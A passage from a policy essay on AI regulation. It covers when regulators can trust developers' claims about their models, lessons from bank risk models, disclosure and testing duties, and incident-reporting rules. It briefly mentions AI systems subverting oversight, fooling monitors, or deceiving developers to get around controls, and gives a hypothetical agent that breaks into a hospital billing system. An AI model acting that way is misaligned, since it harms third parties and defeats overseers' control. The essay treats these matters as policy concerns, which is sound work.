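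Investors are a third audience. A company raising money gains if they believe its next model will do the work of a whole engineering department. It may therefore tell investors that the model is formidable, tell the official who decides about approvals that it is dependable, and tell the official who decides about dangerous capabilities that it is unremarkable. Each description might be defensible on its own, since "capable" and "dangerous" are loose words.

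Before correcting a claim for bias, the regulator has to work out what the speaker gains from it and from whom. It can also compare what the speaker tells different audiences. If a company advertises an agent that can find security flaws unaided, but writes to the regulator that the same agent poses little cyber risk, an official has good reason to ask about the discrepancy, even without having tested the agent.

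### Claims against the speaker's interest

A statement is informative if a speaker would not want to make it when it is false. An admission of danger passes this test when the regulator is the only audience, because a developer that called its harmless model dangerous would incur 8 units of cost and gain almost nothing.

The admission may benefit the company overall, because investors and customers hear it too. Suppose that sounding powerful is worth *g* units to the company in investment and sales. A developer with a harmless model will then call it dangerous whenever *g* is greater than 8. To tell whether a claim is against the speaker's interest, the regulator has to add up the effects on every audience, but it will rarely know *g*.

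OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a hard case. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gave up some sales by doing this, and it gave an argument to members of Congress who wanted stricter rules. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged for itself that the model had crossed it. "Too dangerous to release in full" is also flattering publicity, and OpenAI's launch material called Astra state of the art in cybersecurity.

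On balance, the designation deserves considerable weight as a minimum estimate of the danger, because a company that only wanted to impress investors could have published its benchmark scores and kept selling everything. It deserves far less weight as a maximum, because it provides little evidence about dangers that OpenAI did not flag. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High rather than Critical for biology. That lower rating was in the company's own interest, so an outsider has no reason to trust it as much as the cyber rating.

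Anthropic's index of AI research automation is harder to interpret. The company announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The increase may suggest to investors that the company is pulling ahead, but it may also give legislators a reason to impose new duties, such as those on automated AI research that the revised FRONTIER Act reportedly contains. Because Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is more likely to be too high or too low. Anthropic also chose what counts as leading, and it acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

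Other measures can help put such a figure in context. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure tracks automation perfectly but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. These include the number of researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, how its researchers spend their time and capital's share of research spending. Outsiders could start estimating headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. If an index rose from 1 to 26 while none of these measures moved, a regulator would want to know what "leads" means. A company reporting a high share of automated research could have good oversight of it or almost none. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether people can still oversee the work, for instance by recording cases where AI systems subverted oversight and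 by checking afterwards how well human review performed.

### Why rivals may not correct the record

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) presents a model in which more competition leaves the regulator knowing less. A regulator might hope for the opposite, since a rival has the expertise to contradict a developer that distorts the truth.

In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. An incumbent firm already sells a product based on the old technology, and other firms, the entrants, sell nothing yet. If the regulator approves, every firm brings out a new product of random quality, the best one takes the whole market, and the winner's profit equals its product's quality. The regulator cares about the quality of the winning product, not who makes it, and suffers an extra penalty, representing harm to society, if that quality falls below a certain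 level. The firms know the quality of every new product, while the regulator knows only the odds. Each firm recommends the decision that would earn it the most, and says nothing if the decision makes no difference to it.

An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves, so it will recommend approval whenever it would win the market, even with a harmful product. The regulator can learn from this advice who would win, but not whether the product is good. The incumbent has existing profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the market and earn more than it does now. Since profit equals quality in the model, anything the incumbent recommends is also better for the regulator.

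The trouble is that the incumbent keeps quiet about good technologies that would put it out of business, and this happens more often as rivals multiply. Suppose that each firm's new product has an even chance of beating the old one. The model's assumptions then give these illustrative figures:

| Firms, including the incumbent | Chance that some new product beats the old one | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
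|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator that refuses approval by default will listen only to the incumbent. With ten firms, it would approve one time in ten, although a better product is almost always available. If there are enough firms, the regulator may switch to approving by default, because the best of many products is probably good. It then refuses only when no firm recommends approval, since it can infer from the entrants' silence that the incumbent would win and still prefers the old technology. Adding firms makes a harmful winning product less likely, but when the winner is harmful, it is more likely to belong to an entrant. Entrants ask for approval even when their product is harmful, so the regulator is less likely to learn of the harm.

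Callander and Li illustrate the model with FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant firm, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with AM broadcasts and with television. The regulator cited these fears when it restricted FM, and the restrictions held the technology back for more than a decade.

The result depends on an assumption about how firms behave. With three or more firms, the model also has an outcome in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator can spot and ignore any single firm that deviates. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because it requires firms to lobby for someone else's benefit when they have nothing to gain themselves. Setting it aside seems reasonable for most companies, but would be less so if the regulator could oblige every firm to answer.

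The model has a more serious problem when applied to dangerous AI. The incumbent's advice is useful only because a harmful product is also a poor one that earns little. But an AI system that can break into computer networks may be an excellent product that earns a great deal. Its developer could sincerely recommend it and profit while the public bore the harm. An established developer's recommendation may therefore be no better than a newcomer's when the risk is catastrophic misuse.

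The model is more useful for judging what companies say about each other. If a leading developer warns that a rival's AI system is dangerous, the regulator should remember that the warning would also protect the developer's own sales. If the same developer supports a release that will take customers away from it, its opinion deserves more weight.

Callander and Li consider remedies such as giving the incumbent a temporary monopoly, so that it has less reason to withhold information. That would be a drastic way to get information in an industry with only a handful of leading firms. Their model also covers only technologies whose effects are hard to reverse, that cannot be tested in small trials, and about which firms can offer the regulator no hard evidence. AI developers can often offer such evidence, such as logs, test results and access to their AI models, which gives the regulator a less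 drastic remedy than changing the market.

### What banks did when their own estimates set their duties

Banking offers a large natural experiment in trusting the regulated firm. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors or the state. The international Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Capital is expensive, and a lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less of it.

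Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany, where the rules took effect in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 used their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. This let the researchers compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, one under each system. The banks' estimates of the chance that the company would default were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined capital.

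The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers with loans under the new system defaulted than the banks had predicted. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital against the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than the rules required. Yet the banks charged these borrowers higher interest, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent for loans outside the system. They seem to have known about the risk when they set prices, even if the figures they gave supervisors did not reflect it.

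The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before. The study did not find the cruder fraud of lowering an existing loan's estimate when it moved to the new system, which a supervisor might have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less inclined to feed in unfavourable information that a loan officer picks up but an outsider can't verify. A developer could do the same without falsifying any tests if its staff stopped writing down their suspicions about what a model can do.

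Two other studies looked at who distorts the figures and when. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined the trading desks of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days a quarter. Across 497 quarterly reports, losses exceeded the reported figure on an average of 0.54 days, so the banks looked accurate overall. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its losses exceeded the figure on 1.17 more days in the next quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when accurate figures mattered most.

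Bad risk models could explain some of this. To separate poor modelling from motive, Begley and colleagues used a rule that subjects banks with five or more breaches in a year to closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply at the fifth breach, but its motives do change there, because it already faces much of the penalty for being caught.

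*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares 15 large banks that held shares of the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower, by as much as one percentage point of default probability. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The size of the effect on capital is uncertain. According to the paper, the difference could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets, on which required capital depends, by 33 per cent, but a slide presentation with the same title gives up to 20 per cent. The main finding, that banks with less capital report lower risk, also appears in the journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

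Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest, so much of the variation was probably honest disagreement. However, the banks did differ systematically in how much they expected to lose after a default, and this affected their capital requirements.

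### How far the banking evidence transfers

The banks were under closer supervision than AI developers are now. In Germany, supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to validate it every year and show at least three years of internal use. If estimates drifted under those conditions, it would be optimistic to expect better estimates from a developer whose tests no official has seen.

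Researchers could also measure the drift because lending produces many observable outcomes, usually within a few years. An AI regulator has no such record for catastrophes. A claim that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon may go untested by events for years before a single catastrophe disproves it. With about five very large developers, the regulator also has too few cases to detect an average bias of 25 per cent. It would find it harder than a bank supervisor to catch dishonesty or clear an honest company of suspicion.

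Claims about AI models are in some ways easier to check than banks' risk estimates. Thousands of outsiders use a released model and can contradict its developer within days, while a bank's estimate for a borrower stays confidential. This check doesn't cover internal deployment.

The banks' figures were biased but still useful. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk. By analogy, a developer's judgment about which of its models is most dangerous may be useful even if its estimate of their overall danger is not.

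A bank that understated a default risk by a quarter reduced the capital it had to hold against that loan by something like 12 to 18 per cent, but an AI developer that understates a capability by a quarter might fall below a threshold and avoid the duty altogether. A regulator should therefore trust a developer's estimate even less when deciding whether a duty applies than when adjusting how heavy the duty is.

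A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which ties a bank's capital to the total size of its business regardless of how risky the bank thinks each loan is. A default scope based on training compute or spending is the same kind of rule. It is crude, but it doesn't depend on the developer's assessment of itself.

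### What an unverified claim can still do

The analysis so far supports a rule that regulators may use a developer's unverified claim about its own model to increase the developer's duties, but not to reduce them.

The rule applies the same standard to good and bad news, although it demands supporting evidence only for good news. In the running example, full oversight is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 0.10. For a developer that starts at 0.2, a denial would have to cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 2.2 to justify lighter duties. For a smaller developer that starts at 0.05 and has light oversight by default, an admission would have to raise the odds by almost exactly the same factor to justify heavier duties. The denial fails this test because developers with dangerous and harmless models are equally willing to make it. The admission usually passes because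 a developer with a harmless model would lose 8 units by making it.

If some companies exaggerate to impress investors, the rule does limited damage. The public roughly breaks even, because its share of the cost of overseeing a harmless model is about equal to the harm averted, and the company that exaggerated pays the rest.

The rule should cover only what developers say about themselves. Otherwise, a company could raise a competitor's costs by calling the competitor's model dangerous, as RCA did with FM radio. Developers could still seek lighter duties under the rule. Europe's AI Act already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the compute threshold. The European Commission would give that argument no weight until the developer attached evidence that outsiders could check.

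Unverified claims can also help the regulator decide where to look. An inspector with time to examine only one of a developer's five models could ask which one the company restricts most tightly among its own staff, and examine that one. The inspector could also look for inconsistencies, like the one between the German banks' interest rates and their default estimates. A warning from a rival or a former employee can justify an inspection even if it would not justify a new duty. But a developer that knows its answer will influence what gets inspected has a reason to direct the inspector away from problems, so the inspector should sometimes choose a model that the company did not mention.

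Finally, a claim can record what the company said it believed on a certain date. If a senior manager signs a statement that a named version of a model showed no ability to attack industrial control systems, and internal messages later show that engineers had watched it do so, a court can compare the two. Once a false statement can lead to a penalty, the company has a reason to be truthful. This works only if the statement is precise enough to be proven false, unlike "We take cyber risk very seriously."

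### Does the rule punish candour?

One objection is that the rule rewards companies for staying silent. A company that admits a danger gets heavier duties than a competitor that has the same model and says nothing. Companies will learn to say less, and some will stop looking for dangers they would have to report. The German evidence supports this worry. In the same banks, default estimates that had no effect on capital were roughly accurate or slightly pessimistic, while those that affected capital were seriously biased. OpenAI might have hesitated to call Astra Critical if the label had brought a federal inspector to its offices.

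The objection has little force for a developer already under full oversight, because neither an admission nor silence would change its duties. Letting a denial lower those duties would discourage candour more, since an honest developer would then bear a burden of 8 units that a dishonest one avoided.

It has real force where the default is light, because there a developer loses 8 units by admitting a danger and nothing by staying silent. Ignoring all unverified claims, bad news included, would remove that penalty, but a regulator would then have to leave a model under light oversight even after its developer had said that it could break into computer networks. In the example, that loses 70 units of value each time a developer's warning is true. If fear of the rule instead keeps every developer silent, the regulator applies the same default duties as if it had ignored the claims. It does lose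 the warning itself, which customers, researchers and other governments might have used, and perhaps the testing that produced it.

Regulators can reduce that loss. A company that makes an admission about cyber capability could face extra duties on cybersecurity alone, so that it loses 2 or 3 units by being honest instead of 8. A general duty to test and report would make silence an offence, and lower penalties for companies that report themselves would also help. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on research automation, possibly as industry-wide totals. A total cannot raise any one company's duties, so companies have less reason to distort their figures, but the regulator also can't use it to decide which company to visit.

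## Writing disclosure duties that can be checked

A regulator can justify lighter duties for a developer that proves its model is harmless, but not for one that merely claims it is. The regulator can announce that full oversight applies to every developer in a group except those that supply this proof. Developers with harmless models then have a reason to supply it, and the regulator learns something about those that stay silent.

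### How silence becomes informative

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out this argument, which economists call *unravelling*, in 1981. It applies when a speaker may keep quiet but cannot lie, because the listener can check whatever the speaker discloses.

Suppose five developers have models with expected harms of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, and each wants the regulator to think its model is as harmless as possible. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 20. The developers at 0 and 10 do better by proving their figures. The average of the remaining three is then 30, so the developer at 20 discloses too. That leaves two developers with an average of 35, so the one at 30 also gains by disclosing. The last developer can stay silent, but the regulator knows its figure must be 40. Harbaugh and To (2005) give the standard result that even bad news is disclosed,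 because silence would suggest something worse.

The running example has only two kinds of model, harmless and dangerous. Suppose a developer with a harmless model can prove that it is harmless by spending 5 units, mostly on tests and record-keeping. The developer then avoids 8 units of oversight costs, so it gains 3. A developer with a dangerous model can't provide this proof and stays under full oversight. The policy is worth 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 5 = 10 units per model, compared with 7.6 for the default and 14 if the regulator could identify dangerous models at no cost.

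Asking for proof can also make sense for developers who would otherwise get light oversight. Full oversight of a whole group is worthwhile only if more than about 10 per cent of its models are dangerous. A rule of "prove it or accept full oversight" loses 5 units for each harmless model instead of 8. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the rule is worthwhile when 70*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 0.07. If 8 per cent are dangerous, full oversight for everyone loses about 1.8 units per model, while the rule gains 1.

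### Where the argument breaks down

Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists two assumptions behind unravelling: disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the speaker has the information.

Proof is rarely free, but in the running example, developers with harmless models still come forward as long as proof costs less than the 8 units it saves them. If proof cost more than that, nobody would offer it, and the policy would be worth 7.6 again.

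The other assumption causes more trouble. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a speaker with bad news can stay silent if the listener thinks the speaker may have no news. Suppose five developers that have never tested their models join the earlier group, and their expected harm averages 20. The developers at 0, 10 and 20 still prove their figures. But the other seven average about 24, so the developers at 30 and 40 prefer to stay silent and pass for untested. This hurts the untested developers, because the regulator treats them as more dangerous than they are on average.

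Some developers may also be unable to prove anything, for instance because nobody has a convincing test for the danger. If this is true of 30 per cent of those with harmless models, they stay under full oversight and the policy is worth 14 − 0.56 × 5 − 0.24 × 8 = 9.28 units, which is still better than the default. Of every 44 silent developers, 24 now have harmless models. The regulator can justify keeping all 44 under full oversight, but it would be wrong to treat their silence as proof that their models are dangerous and fine them for it.

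AI companies seem to lose very little by staying silent. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though new companies and questions make the two years hard to compare. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If customers or governments had treated silence as bad news, a company that scored 14 would have had a strong reason to disclose more. The index also measures how much companies disclose rather than whether it is true.

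### The incentive not to look

A legal duty to disclose stops developers from withholding bad results, but it also gives them a reason not to look for any. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses a firm that can pay to find out how much harm its product does to buyers.

More firms test their products when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory, for two reasons. First, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, which would reduce its sales if it had to be disclosed. Second, a firm that doesn't test has more to lose under a voluntary rule, because buyers suspect a silent firm of hiding a bad result. Under a compulsory rule, they assume that it has not tested and that its product is average.

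Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure reveals more of what firms know, but firms run more tests and learn more when disclosure is voluntary. Some of the extra tests produce favorable results, which persuade people to buy products they had been wrong to avoid.

That last benefit is probably less important for frontier AI. In the model, the product harms the people who buy it, so they buy less when they suspect a danger. But a system that can break into hospital networks harms other people, and its customers may not care. Hiding bad news then does more harm to the public than in the model, which strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure.

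How strongly the duty discourages testing depends on the default. Suppose a developer under light oversight thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. If it tests and has to report a danger, it will move to full oversight, which costs it 8 units. The duty to disclose therefore adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 units to the expected cost of testing. A developer will probably test anyway if a large customer is asking for safety results, but one that already saw little point in testing will stop.

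A heavy default reverses the incentive. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can pay 5 units for tests that have an 80 per cent chance of saving it 8 units. It expects to gain 1.4 units, so it tests. The policy is then worth 9 units per model instead of 10, because developers whose models turn out to be dangerous also pay for the tests.

### Who should investigate

Perhaps the regulator should investigate the harm directly. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The more the firm devotes to investigating, the less likely the product is to succeed. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market. Lawmakers set the fines for proven harm, the regulator's power to ban a product without proof, and its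 budget for investigations.

Ideally, whoever can investigate more cheaply would do most of the investigating. But Figueroa and colleagues find that if lawmakers set the three controls so that the regulator makes efficient decisions, the firm stops investigating. When the expected harm is fairly small, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so finding harm would only expose the firm to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The firm could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful its product is, but the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly would then take all the firm's profit.

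Lawmakers can get the firm to investigate only if the expected harm is greater than the product's benefit to consumers. Even then, they have to make the regulator less efficient by allowing bans without proof while limiting its budget and the fines. The firm then investigates to avoid a likely ban. In a numerical example where the product is worth 1 unit to consumers and 1 to the firm, making the regulator less efficient is worthwhile at an expected harm of 1.65 but not at 1.49. At 1.49, the firm would ideally spend 40 per cent of its resources on investigating, but it spends nothing under the best available rules.

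Competition reduces each firm's effort further. In another example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigating. Two rivals spend nothing on investigating if the one that invests more in development nearly always wins the market. If luck matters more, each spends about 30 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is slightly higher than under monopoly.

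The model assumes that everything a firm finds becomes public, so it explains why firms don't look for harms, but not why they hide the ones they find. It also deals with products that are hard to change, such as asbestos. A developer that finds a problem early can often retrain its AI model or restrict access to it, so it has more to gain from looking. The three controls are fines, bans and budgets, and don't include an order to investigate. Lawmakers can still require a firm to look for moderate harms if these controls can't give it enough reason to.

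### When to require testing

A duty to disclose needs a duty to test alongside it wherever a developer is treated more lightly for not knowing whether there is a danger than for reporting one. When light oversight is the default, this applies to every developer. Under a heavy default, most developers will test voluntarily to escape it. Those that put the chance of danger above 37.5 per cent won't, because the tests cost more than they can expect to save. They stay under full oversight, so the regulator loses little.

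A duty to test can also cost more than it is worth. If the test always detects a danger that is present (the next section drops this assumption), the duty is worth 70*p* minus the cost of the test. For a small developer with a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous model, a full set of tests costing 5 units loses 1.5 units on average, while a short screening test costing 1 unit gains 2.5. The regulator could therefore require the short test of every registered developer and the full set only where the short test gives cause for concern.

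Governments often specify tests narrowly. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. An AI developer could likewise pass the required tests and never look at a danger that the rule's drafters forgot. A general duty to investigate any danger that the developer's staff have raised would cover some of the dangers that the required tests miss.

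A duty to test also makes the duty to disclose easier to enforce. To punish a company for hiding a result, the state has to show that the result exists, which may take subpoenas and sworn testimony. If the law also requires the test, a company that discloses no result is at fault whether it hid the result or never ran the test.

A disclosure duty that requires test results works only if the tests exist. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect, and that the agency needs the expertise to verify what it receives. Where no good test exists, a developer can at most describe what it tried.

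### What a checkable disclosure contains

If the law only tells developers to "describe their safety testing", many will write a few paragraphs of reassurance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. The table summarises the standard's six parts and gives a reason for each.

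| What the developer reports | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The danger the test is about, and what results would rule it in or out | The developer can't move the line after seeing the score |
| The number and type of questions, a sample question, and how graders marked the answers | Someone else can write a comparable test |
| The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods | A low score may reflect little effort or a model that refused to answer |
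| Typical and best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty | One lucky or unlucky run can mislead |
| How people did on the same test, or another point of comparison | A score of 60 per cent means little on its own |
| The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreement about it | Later evidence can contradict a precise conclusion |

The entry on safeguards matters because a developer that tests only the public version of its model, which refuses dangerous requests, will get a reassuring score. That score is poor evidence of what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals.

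Small changes to a test can also make scores hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI, when testing its o3 model, rewrote a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols as open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't interpret the score unless the developer documents the change.

For example, a developer might report that a named version of its model, with refusals switched off and web search on, answered 31 of 80 questions correctly on average over ten runs. It would also report that trained biologists averaged 38 and that it had decided beforehand to treat any score above 35 as a warning. An inspector could rerun the test to check the model's score, though the developer may still be wrong about the danger.

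STREAM is a reporting standard, so a developer could follow it perfectly while running a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a detailed report may not let outsiders replicate the results, because the model or the test may be private. A legal duty should therefore also require the developer to keep the logs and an unaltered copy of the tested version for a fixed period, and a named manager to sign the report.

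Some details, such as the questions in a test about pathogens, are too dangerous to publish. STREAM proposes that the developer give these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the public report.

### Disclosing internal use

A report that a developer writes at release comes too late for internal deployment. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments, and the EU Code calls for a description of how a developer has used its model and expects to use it, including to build other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies which facts the developer should give.

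Their own proposal covers any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use the same model. They group the facts under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** scores on benchmarks of AI research skill, and the share of internal computation that goes to these models.
- **Usage:** what tasks the models do, and whether they typically run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
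- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

An inspector could check some of the answers against company records. For example, Charnock and colleagues would ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviewed, and the company's code-review system should hold the answer. Other questions, such as what kinds of task the models do, can be answered in terms too general to be wrong. A legislator choosing from the list should start with the questions that require a number.

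Developers can game even numerical disclosures. Under the proposal, they would report the share of computation as an average over the month before publication. A company that knew the publication date could move its heaviest internal work to a different month, so the regulator should ask for figures covering the whole quarter. To limit the burden, the proposal suggests that developers report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

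Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They argue that developers ultimately benefit when outsiders find worrying practices, because the company can then fix them before they cause an incident. This may be true when a practice is likely to cause a serious accident. But a developer under light oversight also risks 8 units of extra cost, so the regulator shouldn't rely on goodwill.

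### What the laws ask for

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code require less than either proposal. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public. Basic facts from every covered developer; large ones add a summary of risk assessments | Public. Basic facts from every covered developer | Goes to the European Commission's AI Office, with a fuller account of risks and uses |
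| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading, with an exception for good faith | Banned | No ban in the Code, but the AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the seven "basic facts" in New York's report: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and use restrictions, if any. A developer could give almost the same answers for a model that can design a pathogen and for one that can't.

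California requires more of large developers but lets them use their existing documents. According to the same law firm's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer complies with the transparency duty if its system card or model card (the safety document often published with a new model) contains the required information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM because such documents often leave out how the developer ran its tests.

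Incident reports in California can also be brief, and developers don't have to attach logs. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists their contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use.

The law also covers few incidents. If someone steals or alters a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the event counts only if it causes death or injury. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm while amending the bill. One category that does not require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer is left to judge how much the risk has risen.

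*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that developers also report near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Regulators would probably learn much more from these reports, because catastrophes are rare and near misses should be more common. For example, if someone stole a model's weights, officials would want to know immediately, even if nobody had used them to cause harm yet.

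Few people will be able to check the reports California receives. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be redacted even from the versions legislators see. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary. Confidentiality protects sensitive information, but it also prevents a victim or researcher who knows about an incident from checking whether the developer reported it. If the state published just the date and category of each report, outsiders could notice when one was missing.

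As a middle course, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers share information about risks and incidents with the government, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports of their own. A competitor with the same problem could then recognise an implausible report. Commercially sensitive details of how developers build their models would go only to the government.

### When the clock starts

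How strict a reporting deadline is depends on when the clock starts. In a hypothetical incident that qualifies under every set of rules, an AI agent that a developer is using internally breaks into a hospital's billing system on 1 June. The developer's monitoring software flags unusual traffic on 3 June. An engineer confirms on 9 June that the company's agent was responsible. After three weeks of discussion, the company's lawyers decide on 30 June that the break-in meets the legal definition of an incident.

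SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report. That deadline is 18 June if the software's alert counts as discovery, or 24 June if the engineer's confirmation does.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, writing before the 2026 amendments, describe that period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, the report is due on 3 July, nine days after the later of the two Californian dates, even though New York's period is much shorter. The developer could postpone the report further by taking longer to decide.

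The EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that became aware on 9 June would have to report by 14 June.

A well-drafted deadline would therefore run from evidence of an incident, with the legal classification decided later. The law should also specify whose knowledge counts, since a company can otherwise argue that it knew nothing until a senior manager read the engineer's message. In the example, the law could require a short notice within 72 hours of the engineer's confirmation and a full report two weeks later. If the developer can correct the first notice without penalty, it has less reason to wait until it is certain. A separate duty to review alerts promptly would cover companies that leave them unread.

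### Making a statement falsifiable

California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. New York's ban covers every frontier developer. But *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance-training organisation IRMI, describes a penalty that applies only to large developers, so a small one that lied about its model would break the law without facing that penalty.

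SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible because honest experts will sometimes be wrong about a new technology. But it may also protect a developer that avoided learning about its model's risks. If a company wrote that its model posed little cyber risk without having tested it properly, a prosecutor would have to show that the belief was unreasonable, and would have few internal results to use as evidence.

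Lawmakers can keep the exemption for judgments about risk and still require companies to state what they did. For example, a company might state, "Three engineers spent 400 hours trying to make this version attack an industrial control system, and it never succeeded." That statement is true or false regardless of what the company believed, and inspectors should be able to check it against the company's timesheets and logs.

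## Testing capability: what a result can and cannot establish

Suppose inspectors check the timesheets and confirm that three engineers spent 400 hours trying to make the model attack an industrial control system, and that it never succeeded. The model may still be able to do it, because a fourth engineer might have written a better instruction or given it a tool that the other three left out. A single success, however, would have proved that the model has the ability.

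A capability test therefore shows the least a model can do, and the model may be capable of more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Their clearest example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test it exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The low first result therefore reflected the testers' methods.

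The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out that an AI system has a given harmful capability.

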